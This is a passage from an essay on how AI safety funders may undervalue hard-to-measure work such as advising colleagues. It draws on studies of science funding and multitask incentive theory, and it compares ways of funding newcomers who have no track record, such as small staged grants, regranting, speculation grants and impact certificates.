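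Finally, there may be too few suitable applicants. One fund manager said the fund made fewer policy and advocacy grants mainly because it received few applications for them. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that only a handful of established advocacy groups in the American AI safety movement are able to use the money that is about to arrive. He disagrees with these groups about strategy, which gives him a reason to want new ones, but his account matches Green-Lowe's count. But funders helped create this shortage. More than ten fellowships train AI safety researchers, and until recently there were almost none for advocates.

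These explanations predict different things, so better data could help to separate them.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Bias towards legible work | Among grants near the bar, helpers do more good than researchers |
| Tax rules | Mainly groups that lobby have trouble, and least with donors who don't need a deduction |
| Donors' limits | Funders also refuse easily checked work in the excluded areas |
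| Doubts about quality | Refused applicants later do worse than the weakest grantees |
| Too few grantmakers | Funders support more hard-to-check work after they hire more staff |
| Too few applicants | Helpers who apply succeed as often as researchers with equally strong evidence |

Several of them are probably true at once. A funder could have too few staff, receive few applications from people like Daniel, and still underestimate the ones it gets.

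### Evidence from science

Researchers have studied related biases in science, where they can get reviewers' scores. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl ran a medical grant competition at a leading university. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers and hid the applicants' names, so neither reputation nor the choice of reviewer could explain the scores. They called a proposal novel if it combined subjects that earlier papers had rarely or never combined.

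Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier draft, the researchers estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. That could move a proposal from the 82nd percentile to below the 78th, which would lose it the grant if only the top fifth were funded. Doubts about whether the research was feasible explained only a small part of the penalty. But the researchers didn't report whether the novel projects went on to do as well as the others, so the reviewers may have been right to mark them down.

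*Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, examined research articles from 2001 in every field and called an article novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the 1 per cent most cited, but not in the first three years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder that judged researchers by their recent citations and the journals they published in would therefore undervalue some of the best work.

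The study covers only published articles, so it leaves out novel projects that failed completely. Its measure may also partly pick up work that crosses disciplines, which isn't always new. Citations are themselves a legible measure of success, so the study shows that one legible measure can take years to catch up with another, but not how either relates to good that nobody records.

A small initial advantage can also grow. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared recent PhDs who scored just above the funding line in a €2 billion Dutch grant programme with those who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. The study found no evidence that the winners had achieved more with their first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers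 applied for fewer grants afterwards.

If AI safety works the same way, Ruth's first grant may help her get the next one even if she did nothing special with it, and Daniel may stop applying. An outcome test of later grants would miss people who had stopped applying. Leicht describes a similar process among advocacy groups, where the biggest networks gain connections and track records that help them raise more money.

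But early refusals don't always have lasting effects on good researchers. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) made a similar comparison among young scientists who had applied to NIH. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. The refusals may have driven out weaker researchers, though the study suggests this doesn't explain the whole difference.

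*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, is the most encouraging study for people who want funders to be more patient. It compared 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. The institute funded people instead of projects, typically for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants were shorter and depended more on a detailed plan.

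The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the 1 per cent most cited. They were also 35 per cent more likely to publish something that was cited less than their least cited earlier work. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if freedom encourages people to take risks.

Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the scientists' earlier careers, but the institute may have spotted promise that the records didn't show. It gave them money and prestige as well as freedom. Above all, its scientists already had superb track records. The study supports giving people like Ruth more time and fewer conditions, but it doesn't show what would happen if a funder did the same for someone with no visible record.

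None of these studies directly tests for a bias against illegible work, which is different from novel work. Ruth could write a very novel paper, and Daniel could give conventional advice. But the studies do show that careful expert reviewers can penalise an unfamiliar kind of work, and that short-term measures can make the penalty look justified.

### Legible and illegible safety problems

In 2025 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, applied the idea of legibility to safety problems rather than to people's achievements. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI system before it is solved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so the same people may release the system before it is solved.

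Dai argues that work on legible problems may have little value or even do harm. If leaders are holding back very powerful AI until a problem is solved, solving it sooner brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they haven't noticed. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also suspects funders neglect problems that leaders can't see, because funders often can't see them either.

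Suppose researchers will solve a hidden problem in 2034, and companies will release a dangerous system as soon as somebody solves a visible one. If extra grants bring the solution to the visible problem forward from 2033 to 2031, companies will release the system three years before the hidden problem is solved instead of one year before. But if companies will release the system in 2031 whatever happens, the same grants mean that only the hidden problem is still unsolved at release.

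The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait, which several readers doubted. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Others thought that competition would push companies to release systems with known, serious flaws. If these readers are right, solving legible problems is useful, without the drawback the argument claims.

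Another reader distrusted any argument that a real improvement is bad because of how people will respond to it. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could defend their work in the same way, since that work also does harm only if somebody releases a system before it is safe. The reply is fair, but it shows only that indirect harm is possible. Weighing that harm against the direct benefit still requires estimating how long companies would otherwise have waited to release their systems.

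Another objection is that legible problems may come first. Dai credits it to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learning to align today's models may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones, which is a less legible problem. Dai would ask how strong that connection is, and whether even less legible problems deserve the effort more.

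Both sides cite RLHF most often as their example. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard way to train commercial models. One of Dai's readers thought RLHF had made the hidden problems worse. Its adoption fits the idea that solving a visible problem helps companies sell AI, but we don't know how much longer they would have waited to sell it without RLHF.

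Even if Dai is right, his argument doesn't support Daniel over Ruth. Ruth could write a paper that explains a hidden danger to policymakers, which would be legible work on an illegible problem. Daniel could advise people on problems that every AI company already understands. A funder could treat the two fairly and still put too much money into familiar problems. An outcome test might not reveal this, because the evaluator could have the same blind spots as the funder.

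### Data that could settle the question

To test for bias towards legible work, a funder would need to release data on every application, including those it refused. The data would need to include the amount requested, the kind of work, the funder's score before the decision, how long the grantmaker spent on the application, and the main reason for any refusal. A short list of reasons, such as tax, a donor's limits, quality or lack of time, would distinguish between most of the rival explanations. Someone outside the funder should classify the work as easy or hard to check, without seeing the scores or results.

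She would also need to know how refused applicants did later. Two or three years after the decision, reviewers could look at what each applicant had done and talk to people who had worked with them. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know who had received a grant, though in such a small field they would often guess. Without this information, she could still compare the weakest grants of each kind, but she couldn't check how good the refused applicants were.

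Some useful groups of applications already exist, such as the 28 per cent of LTFF's earlier 2022 grants that fell short of its later, higher bar. Those grants were probably all fairly close to the bar, so an evaluator could compare the helpers among them with the researchers. LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year at the time, so there are probably only a few dozen such grants. With 21 helpers and 21 researchers, and results as variable as before, she would have a good chance of detecting a gap only if it were at least about 17 points. Because LTFF has since closed, its managers could probably share old scores more easily than the managers of a fund that still has to work with its applicants.

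Another group comes from grantmaking.ai, an open funding round that gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed applicants got no money from the round. Following them as well as the 33 funded applicants may show whether the round chose well among those its reviewers endorsed.

A funder with several grantmakers could learn more by comparing the stricter ones with the more generous ones. Economists have used this method to study bias in bail decisions, because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. If a fund also assigned applications at random, it could use the comparison to study the extra grants that the more generous grantmakers approved and the stricter ones would have refused, which are the grants near the bar.

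The cleanest method would be to choose among borderline applicants by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation already draws lots when it can't separate applications of similar quality. An AI safety fund could do so for everyone who scores within a point or so of its funding threshold, and then follow both the winners and the losers. The fund would lose very little, since by its own estimate these applicants are about equally good. If the helpers gained much more from winning than the researchers did, the fund should lower its threshold for helpers.

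Applicants have good reasons to want privacy, and a public score could damage someone's career, but funders don't have to publish the data. Danielle Li studied NIH's refused applications without revealing who had written them. AI safety funders could pool their records to get a large enough sample and share them with one or two outside researchers on similar terms. They would also have to agree on what counts as helping others before anyone looked at the results, so that neither side could choose the labels that support its case.

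## How applicants change their work to be seen

Funders also affect what people do before they apply. If Daniel notices that people with papers get grants, he may give less advice and write a paper instead. An outcome test wouldn't detect this, because he would apply as a researcher.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests left out.

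In the model, a worker puts more effort into a task until the reward for doing a little more is no longer worth the effort. If all her tasks draw on the same hours, an extra hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task she spends it on, so she will divide her time only if the tasks pay equally well. Extra work on a task that nobody can measure earns her nothing, so any bonus for the other task draws all her effort away from it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task perfectly. They thought this might explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry would take less care over details.

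Suppose Ruth works 40 hours a week, with *p* hours on papers and *h* hours on helping colleagues, and the good she does is:

value = 10√*p* + 10√*h*

Because of the square roots, the first hours on each task do the most good. If she spends 20 hours on each, the total value is 89.4. If her next grant depends only on papers, and the grant is all she cares about, she spends all 40 hours on papers, and the total value falls by 29 per cent, to 63.2. She would have to work 80 hours a week on papers to bring it back to 89.4. But a funder that looks only at papers would think its policy had worked, because the value of her papers rises by 41 per cent.

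In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) explains that even without bonuses, people who want to impress whoever controls their careers favour work that shows. A grant applicant whose salary runs out in a year is in that position.

Companies seem to take the problem seriously. Holmström cites studies of the electronics industry, where firms tended to use salespeople on fixed wages when sales performance was hard to evaluate or when work other than selling mattered, and independent agents on commission otherwise. These findings fit the model, but they don't measure how strongly AI safety applicants respond to funders.

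### When the effect is weak

Many people in AI safety care about more than their next grant. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun guesses that one independent researcher could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company. Holmström and Milgrom allow for such people by assuming that workers enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it without extra pay.

If Ruth keeps 10 hours a week for helping, the value is 86.4, which is 3 per cent below the best possible. With 5 hours, it is 9 per cent below. So a moderate shift towards papers does little harm in this example, and most of the damage comes from giving up help altogether. But the example assumes that a few hours of help are very useful. If Ruth's best help means following a colleague's project for months, cutting back could do much more harm.

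The effect also depends on whether the two tasks compete. If we ignore the cost of making someone's income depend on luck, Holmström and Milgrom's formula amounts to this:

best reward for an hour on papers = value of that hour − value of the help it displaces

Suppose an hour spent on papers and an hour spent helping colleagues are each worth 1. If each extra hour on papers displaces half an hour of help, the best reward for an hour on papers is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best reward is zero. But if writing makes helping easier, so that each hour on papers leads to an extra half hour of help, the best reward is 1.5. A funder should therefore worry less about rewarding papers when their authors also answer colleagues' questions about the same subject.

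A broader measure would help too. If the funder gives equal credit for an hour of either task, Ruth has no reason to neglect her colleagues. But the evidence of how much she helps them is noisy, so a strong reward for it would partly reward luck. In the model, the employer has to weaken both rewards to keep them equal.

Holmström and Milgrom's other solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A funder could judge Ruth by her papers and pay Daniel a fixed salary to help people, without expecting him to publish. The funder would still need a way to identify people like Daniel among everyone who applies for a fixed salary.

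### Choosing projects that will show results

First-hand accounts of how AI safety applicants respond to funders are anecdotes, often from people who had trouble getting money, so we can't use them to estimate how common each response is.

One independent researcher wrote that it was easy to get a first grant for a year or two, but that he saw no plan for supporting people after that. If a grant lasts a year and the funder decides on renewal after nine months, someone with an 18-month project will have little to show by then, so it is safer to choose a project that produces a paper before the decision.

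Braun's impression is that jobs and funding both favour unambitious research, because ambitious proposals seldom have good short-term milestones and are hard to evaluate. One reader agreed about jobs but not about funding. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that roughly $40 million had gone in one year to researchers who use mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety, more than Coefficient had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The grantmaker didn't think this settled how strongly funders discourage ambition, and wanted to spend more on such work.

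Other readers questioned whether ambition was what the field needed. Small projects give quick feedback, which is especially useful to beginners, and one reader thought trying to be ambitious often made people's research worse. An outsider can't tell whether someone chose a short project to appeal to a funder or because it was a sensible choice.

Applicants also have good reason to pick subjects that funders like. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) described 21 areas of technical research, marking the funder's favourites with stars and those that faced a higher bar with daggers. It advised applicants who had a choice to avoid the areas marked with daggers. This openly steers applicants towards the funder's priorities, which does good if the funder has chosen well but concentrates research in the wrong areas if it has chosen badly.

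One commenter on *Prometheus's Shortform* claimed that since the collapse of FTX, researchers had to be "consciously optimizing for getting funding" and that funders preferred subjects Open Philanthropy had endorsed. Apart, by contrast, says it could have raised money more easily by working on popular subjects with open calls, but it wanted to explore neglected ones.

Some people change their job rather than their subject. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that researchers often get more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who start organisations. If so, someone who would be good at starting one has a reason to write papers instead. This is the post's judgement about the field, and its list of successful founders who also do a lot of research could simply mean that research experience helps founders.

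The mix of work can shift even if no applicant changes their work to be seen. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, whether or not the results matter.

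Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. At each renewal, half of the first group and 90 per cent of the second have enough results to keep their funding. After two renewals, 25 people are still working on hard problems and 81 on easy ones. The funder has applied the same rule to everyone, but the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to less than a quarter.

Alice and Bob are hypothetical, and the essay assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, though it acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. It blames researchers as well as funders, describing some who turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they can't see where to start.

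### Writing up, claiming credit and moving

Suppose a researcher spends a week testing an idea, finds that it doesn't work, and tells the three colleagues who were thinking of trying it. They can all move on to other ideas. But her next grantmaker won't know about this work unless she writes it up, which might take another week.

Some people resent the time spent writing about their work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Apart, however, concluded after its funding crisis that it should have told the AI safety community more about its work. This is one organisation's view of its own troubles, but others in its position would probably reach the same conclusion.

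Applicants can also improve their track records by claiming credit for results that others contributed to. Few people would say they do this, so first-hand accounts are scarce. Apart's appeal listed jobs its participants later got and places they won on programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. Apart was entitled to mention these, but those programmes could list the same people.

Outright manipulation is at the far end of this scale. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, which pressed its branches to sell each customer more products. Some managers opened accounts without telling the customers. The accounts earned the bank almost nothing, and it had to pay $185 million in penalties. Nobody has reported anything comparable among AI safety grantees, but they face a similar temptation whenever a funder counts something they can produce without doing any good.

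Moving closer to funders is expensive, and some people can't do it. Linsefors got her grant with the help of someone she met after moving to London, and Apart regretted not spending more time near its funders. A computer science graduate who posts as rmoehn stayed in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, for his family's sake. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he described missing the everyday contact through which researchers in the main cities get to know one another. These are three anecdotes, and moving may also have improved people's research by introducing them to other researchers as well as grantmakers.

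### Leaving the field

rmoehn spent four years trying to become an AI safety researcher. He had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, then applied to LTFF and another fund, and both refused. He thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent two years learning the basics of machine learning. A job application could take him up to a week, which distracted him from research. He later decided that early projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area.

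This is only one person's story, and he blamed himself rather than the funders. But it shows that someone who pursues visible results too soon can end up with fewer of them.

Prometheus left a job in cybersecurity in 2022 to study AI safety on an LTFF grant. Organisations that later turned them down said they had received 400 to 700 applications for the job. Prometheus couldn't decide whether to persist or move on. This is another single case, and competition seems to have been at least as much of an obstacle as a preference for visible work.

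People may also give up because they can't see their own impact. One effective altruist described a feedback loop in which someone works hard, sees no sign that the work is helping, and concludes that it isn't. They then put in less effort, achieve less, and find the next year even more discouraging.

Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how likely they were to hear of a success. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his advice does good. If it does, he has a 20 per cent chance of hearing about it within a year. If it doesn't, he will hear nothing. After a year of silence, he should lower his estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. But if he wrongly assumes that he had a 90 per cent chance of hearing about a success, he will lower his estimate to 9 per cent and probably quit.

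The same writer admitted that some of these people might be right to leave, because they really were achieving nothing and could do more good elsewhere. He suspected this wasn't usually the case, since he knew people who had recovered, through luck or friends' help, and gone on to do work that others could see. However, he was less likely to hear about people who left and did well in another field, or who stayed and never achieved much.

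People who leave AI safety research can return to it. One of rmoehn's readers gave it up around 2005 and came back in 2017, after a career in software had given them money and confidence.

### What visible work gains

Some of the pressure to publish is good for the field. Other people can correct a mistake only if they can see it. Holmström and Milgrom thank a reader, Frøystein Gjesdal, for finding two errors in an earlier draft of their paper. He couldn't have done that if they had only talked about their idea over lunch. (His help would itself be invisible if they hadn't thanked him.)

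Written work also reaches people the author has never met. Suppose the researcher with the failed idea needs 20 hours to write it up, and doing so would save one stranger 40 hours of work. The write-up is worth her time if the chance that such a stranger exists is above 50%. Several of rmoehn's readers thanked him for describing his failure, and one, who was starting a master's degree, said his account was a reason to settle on a research area sooner.

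Publishing doesn't guarantee serious criticism. According to Transformer, young AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field's circle of like-minded people. A commenter on Transformer replied that most people who go through MATS publish at main conferences, and that the exceptions do work that academics don't find interesting. If that is right, and academic papers were required, some research would be checked better but other useful research would be pushed aside.

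Visible work matters most to people without contacts. A grantmaker in San Francisco can read a paper by a stranger in Kagoshima as easily as one by a colleague. Apart says its research competitions let anyone enter the field on the quality of their work, whatever their CV. Whether or not that is true, a competition gives entrants without contacts some work to show funders.

If funders stopped rewarding papers, applicants would still try to impress them, probably by spending more time at conferences, at parties and in shared houses. A paper written mainly to win a grant may still teach its readers something, while an evening spent charming a grantmaker mostly benefits the applicant.

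### Records that take little time

An applicant can make useful work easier to see, without switching to different work, by keeping notes on it. Spending 15 minutes a week on notes takes about 0.6 per cent of a 40-hour week, or 13 hours a year.

| What to record | Example | What a funder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | "3 March: 70 per cent chance that Tom's pilot study finds no effect" | Compare his forecasts with the results |
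| People helped | "Commented on Priya's draft. She is happy to take a call" | Ask Priya what she changed |
| Decisions changed | "Tom planned six months on a new benchmark. After we talked he ran a two-week test, then dropped it" | Ask Tom, and read his original plan |
| Failures | "Spent five weeks on a course that only four people finished. I advertised it too late" | Find out whether he ran the next one better |

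He should date every entry, as in his log of introductions. If he emails his forecasts to a colleague, he can't quietly change them later. He should also name anyone else who contributed to a decision.

Daniel will be more willing to admit his failures if the funder asks every applicant for theirs. The funder can check a sample of his entries, but it shouldn't reward him for how many he has, or he will start introducing people who have no reason to meet.

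## Funding people before they have a visible record

Notes on past work help only people who have already done something worth recording. Maya has just finished a course and wants to try research. She has no papers or work log, and nobody could describe her work to a grantmaker. Unless someone pays her before she has that evidence, she will have to live on her savings while she produces it.

People have proposed or tried at least eight ways of paying someone like Maya. They differ in who makes the decision, how much they cost and how they go wrong. There is little good evidence about the results of most of them.

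### Small first grants

The simplest method is to make a small grant and look at the results. At $50,000 a year, $25,000 pays for six months of Maya's work, which gives the funder evidence that no referee could have supplied. The grantmaker doesn't need to know much about her beforehand, because a mistake would cost only $25,000. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, began making fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it planned to raise its total from $400,000 to about $4 million.

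The best-known success is the $250,000 grant in 2019 that led to MATS. Alexander Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 MATS employed a few dozen people and accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reported that over 80 per cent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security, though a programme that selective would have many successful alumni even if it taught them little. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. That can't have influenced the 2019 grant, but it is a reason not to rely on his praise alone.

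The early grants were also less speculative than the story suggests, because at each stage the funder could look at what had happened so far. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University*, the public record that matches Berger's sum and year, describes a $250,000 grant in December 2019 to expand the work of Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". If this is the grant Berger means, the money first went to two academics at a centre that Open Philanthropy already supported. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists another $1.5 million over two years from January 2021, for student fellowships, research and other activities. Open Philanthropy then gave $195,000 specifically to MATS, and about five times as much for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

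Berger told Semafor that Coefficient's early bets on AI had "aged really well". The early bets he describes in his letter all succeeded, including two outside AI, on campaigners for more housing in American cities and on a young lawyer whom the organisation hired to run its farm animal programme despite worrying about his inexperience. These examples don't show how often such bets fail. A funder that made ten speculative grants of $250,000 and one that made a thousand could both cite MATS as a success. If it were the only success each had, the first would have spent $2.5 million to get it and the second $250 million.

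### Twenty small grants or four large ones

Suppose 20 people without records apply to a fund. Four would do outstanding work and the other 16 would achieve nothing with the money, but the fund can't tell which are which. It could give $425,000 each to the four who look best now, or it could give all 20 people $25,000 each and then another $300,000 each to the four who did best. Both plans cost $1.7 million.

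If the fund is right about 30 per cent of its choices at the start, the four large grants get $510,000 to outstanding people. If it is right about 60 per cent after seeing six months of work, the second round gets $720,000 to them. They also received $100,000 in the first round, so the total is $820,000. Staged grants win whenever:

$1.2 million × later accuracy + $100,000 > $1.7 million × initial accuracy

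| Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after six months | Useful money, four large grants | Useful money, staged grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | $510,000 | $820,000 |
| 30% | 30% | $510,000 | $460,000 |
| 60% | 75% | $1,020,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | 100% | $1,360,000 | $1,300,000 |

A fund that knows little about its applicants has the most to gain from small grants. If it is already right about applicants more than about 76 per cent of the time, staged grants are the worse choice, even if it could learn everything it needs to know from six months of work.

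The second row shows a risk for work like Daniel's. The fund may learn nothing about his impact from six months of advice, because the people he advised haven't finished anything yet. The short deadline would also push applicants towards quick projects.

The example assumes that all 20 people accept. Someone with a secure job may not leave it for $25,000 and a one in five chance of more. Suppose two of the four outstanding people refuse, and the fund identifies the other two at the same rate as before. On average, 1.2 outstanding people then get a large grant, and the useful money falls to $410,000, which is less than with the four large grants. The fund could make the offer safer by giving each of the 16 unsuccessful people another $5,000 while they look for work, for $80,000 in total.

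Four large grants are also better if a project needs $425,000 to work at all, since a staged grantee gets only $325,000. Reviewing 20 people's work for the staged grants would cost about $220,000, assuming ten hours per person and the earlier estimate of what a grantmaker's time is worth.

### Regranting

A fund that can't get to know more applicants can give grant budgets to people who already know them. The Future Fund, which spent money from FTX, set out in 2022 to test this approach on a large scale, alongside an open call for applications and grants led by its own staff. In its first public update, it reported 262 grants and investments across all its methods, worth about $132 million in total, or roughly $500,000 each on average.

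FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received money they had been promised. The experiment ended before anyone could find out whether the regrantors had chosen better than the staff. The collapse also showed that regranting can fail however good the regrantors' judgement is, because a hundred people making independent choices can still all depend on one donor.

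Manifund continues the practice on a much smaller scale. By the end of June 2026, its 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. In the last 15 months of that period they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, about half of them for $5,000 or less. Some grants went to people with little visible record. One regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $32,000 to fund someone's three-month move into AI safety research and engineering. Another, Ryan Kidd, gave $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo.

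More than half of the money went instead to eight projects, several of which were already well known to funders. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, a research group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 of it, had asked the group to apply. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and said Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. His account is unusually good evidence of help that would be hard to trace from outside, because he was both the funder and the person who benefited.

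Regranting could reward Daniel in the same way if he had helped a regrantor. Suppose the field has 1,000 people and he has helped ten of them, chosen at random. With 22 regrantors, there is about a 20 per cent chance that he has helped at least one. With 100 regrantors, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. But Maya hasn't helped anyone yet, and if she doesn't know any of the 100 regrantors, the increase may not help her.

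Regrantors can decide in days, and relying on them saves a funder's staff time. But each regrantor can favour friends, with nobody to overrule the decision. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, so outsiders can object, but its list of grants doesn't include what the recipients went on to achieve.

Some programmes let insiders nominate people for grants but don't give them a budget to spend. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had too little capacity to evaluate anyone else. A researcher without a track record could therefore be considered if one of these experts nominated her. FAR.AI planned to hold public calls for proposals later.

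### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also lets individual advisers choose grants, but it adjusts their budgets according to how well they choose. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes the advisers as volunteers who can make grants at any time of year, outside the fund's main process.

The fund records each grant in what it calls "impact futures". According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, the main process later evaluates the grants, and each volunteer's budget rises or falls with the result. In a simple version of such a rule, Amira gives Daniel $20,000, the evaluators later decide his work was worth $60,000, and her budget grows by $40,000. Ben gives $20,000 to a project they consider worthless, and his budget shrinks by $20,000. After enough grants, the better judges should control more of the money.

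This gives volunteers a reason to back a stranger who looks promising over a friend who doesn't. It also makes the evaluators' job easier, because they can look at what a grantee did with the money instead of guessing what they might do.

However, the volunteers earn larger budgets by agreeing with the evaluators, who may be wrong. If Daniel's advice saved two projects and the evaluators never heard about it, Amira loses money even though she was right. She may then prefer applicants who will have a paper to show by the time of the evaluation. Luck matters too, since a volunteer with good judgment who makes four grants a year could still have a bad year.

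Granted AI, a site that lists grants, reports that over 95 per cent of SFF applications receive a speculation grant. SFF guarantees consideration in its main round only to applicants who have won one. If the second-hand figure is right, this requirement excludes very few people, but a speculation grant is also weaker evidence about an applicant.

### Active grantmaking and Project Tailwind

Berger thinks many of Coefficient Giving's best grants came from active grantmaking, where staff had to recruit a founder or more or less create an organisation before there was anything to support. He acknowledges that new grantees take far more work per dollar at first than existing ones, but thinks they can do more good later.

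In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders. *Project Tailwind* combines this call with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct approaches to possible founders, and pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient Giving offers larger sums to teams that can provide more evidence, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Amount and length | Who it suits |
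|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months | People developing an idea, even without a legal entity |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months | A team ready to launch, with a legal entity or able to set one up quickly |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | A world-class founding team, or an organisation with a strong record |

A team that makes good progress can apply for seed money after as little as three months. This resembles the staged example, but the first grants are much larger. Coefficient doesn't require founders to have run an organisation before, and one strength it looks for is an excellent record of identifying talent. Daniel might qualify on that basis if he could show that the people he introduced had done well. But he would have to want to build something large, because the smallest grant is four times the salary he asked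 for.

Maya's chances look worse. When Coefficient Giving invites a candidate to submit a proposal, it still asks for their track record. It expects to find many of the right people among the staff of leading AI companies, who mostly have good records and well-connected colleagues. It also doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it may stop accepting them if too many arrive. A stranger may therefore never hear back, while a candidate recommended by a scout can at least ask the scout what happened.

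The bounty could bring in people whom Coefficient's staff would never have met. But anyone who stands to collect it has a reason to exaggerate, so the grantmaker shouldn't treat a referral as a reference. Also, if she has spent three months persuading a founder to leave a job, she will find it hard to conclude that the founder's plan is poor. A colleague who took no part in the recruitment would be better placed to judge the first grant and whether to renew it.

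Berger worries about funders that believe they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Active grantmaking can find people without records, but they may end up working on the grantmaker's idea even if they had a better one. Tailwind does accept ideas that aren't on its list, but it is too new to have results.

### Free housing and time

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, houses people in a former hotel in Blackpool, England, while they study or work on projects. Its founder says one of his main reasons for starting it was to let people work without pressure to produce legible results. One guest, who stayed for two weeks, valued this because he thought many kinds of work show no results until many parts come together at once.

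Housing is cheap compared with a salary. If a room and meals cost $12,000 a year, the $50,000 that would pay Daniel for a year could support four residents. Each would have to do only about a quarter as much good as Daniel for the money to be equally well spent, so the people who choose residents can accept weaker evidence. They also learn more about a resident over a few months than a grantmaker could from three phone calls.

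But the hotel still had to show results to its own donors, even though it freed its guests from having to show any. The founder said that it had received a good amount of support, but that many potential supporters seemed to be waiting for a big success, and that it had been running short of money for a year. It had also begun to compile lists of what residents had produced.

Free housing also suits some people much better than others. Someone with children, a sick parent or visa restrictions can't easily move to Blackpool. People with good alternatives may not want to, so the residents could be weaker on average than people who apply for a salary. The lists of outputs aren't enough to tell whether they are, because they leave out what residents would have done elsewhere and any work that couldn't be listed.

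### Paying afterwards

A funder can avoid guessing who will succeed by awarding prizes for work that has already succeeded. But researchers have to cover their own costs until they win, and a $100,000 prize in three years doesn't help someone without savings pay rent now.

Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem by bringing in investors. Maya sells shares in whatever good her project may do and lives on the proceeds. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the shares from the investors as a reward. Suppose an investor puts in $50,000 and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a foundation will pay $240,000 in three years. The expected payment is $60,000, a return of about 6 per cent a year. The investor may know Maya's work far better than any foundation does. Supporters hope that many investors, each familiar with a few small projects, will together find the good ones that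 large funders have no time to assess.

A system of impact certificates needs careful records, or somebody could sell the same achievement twice. One standard form, called a hypercert, records what the work was, when it happened and who contributed. Manifund has used a simpler form, starting with a set of small grants for forecasting projects.

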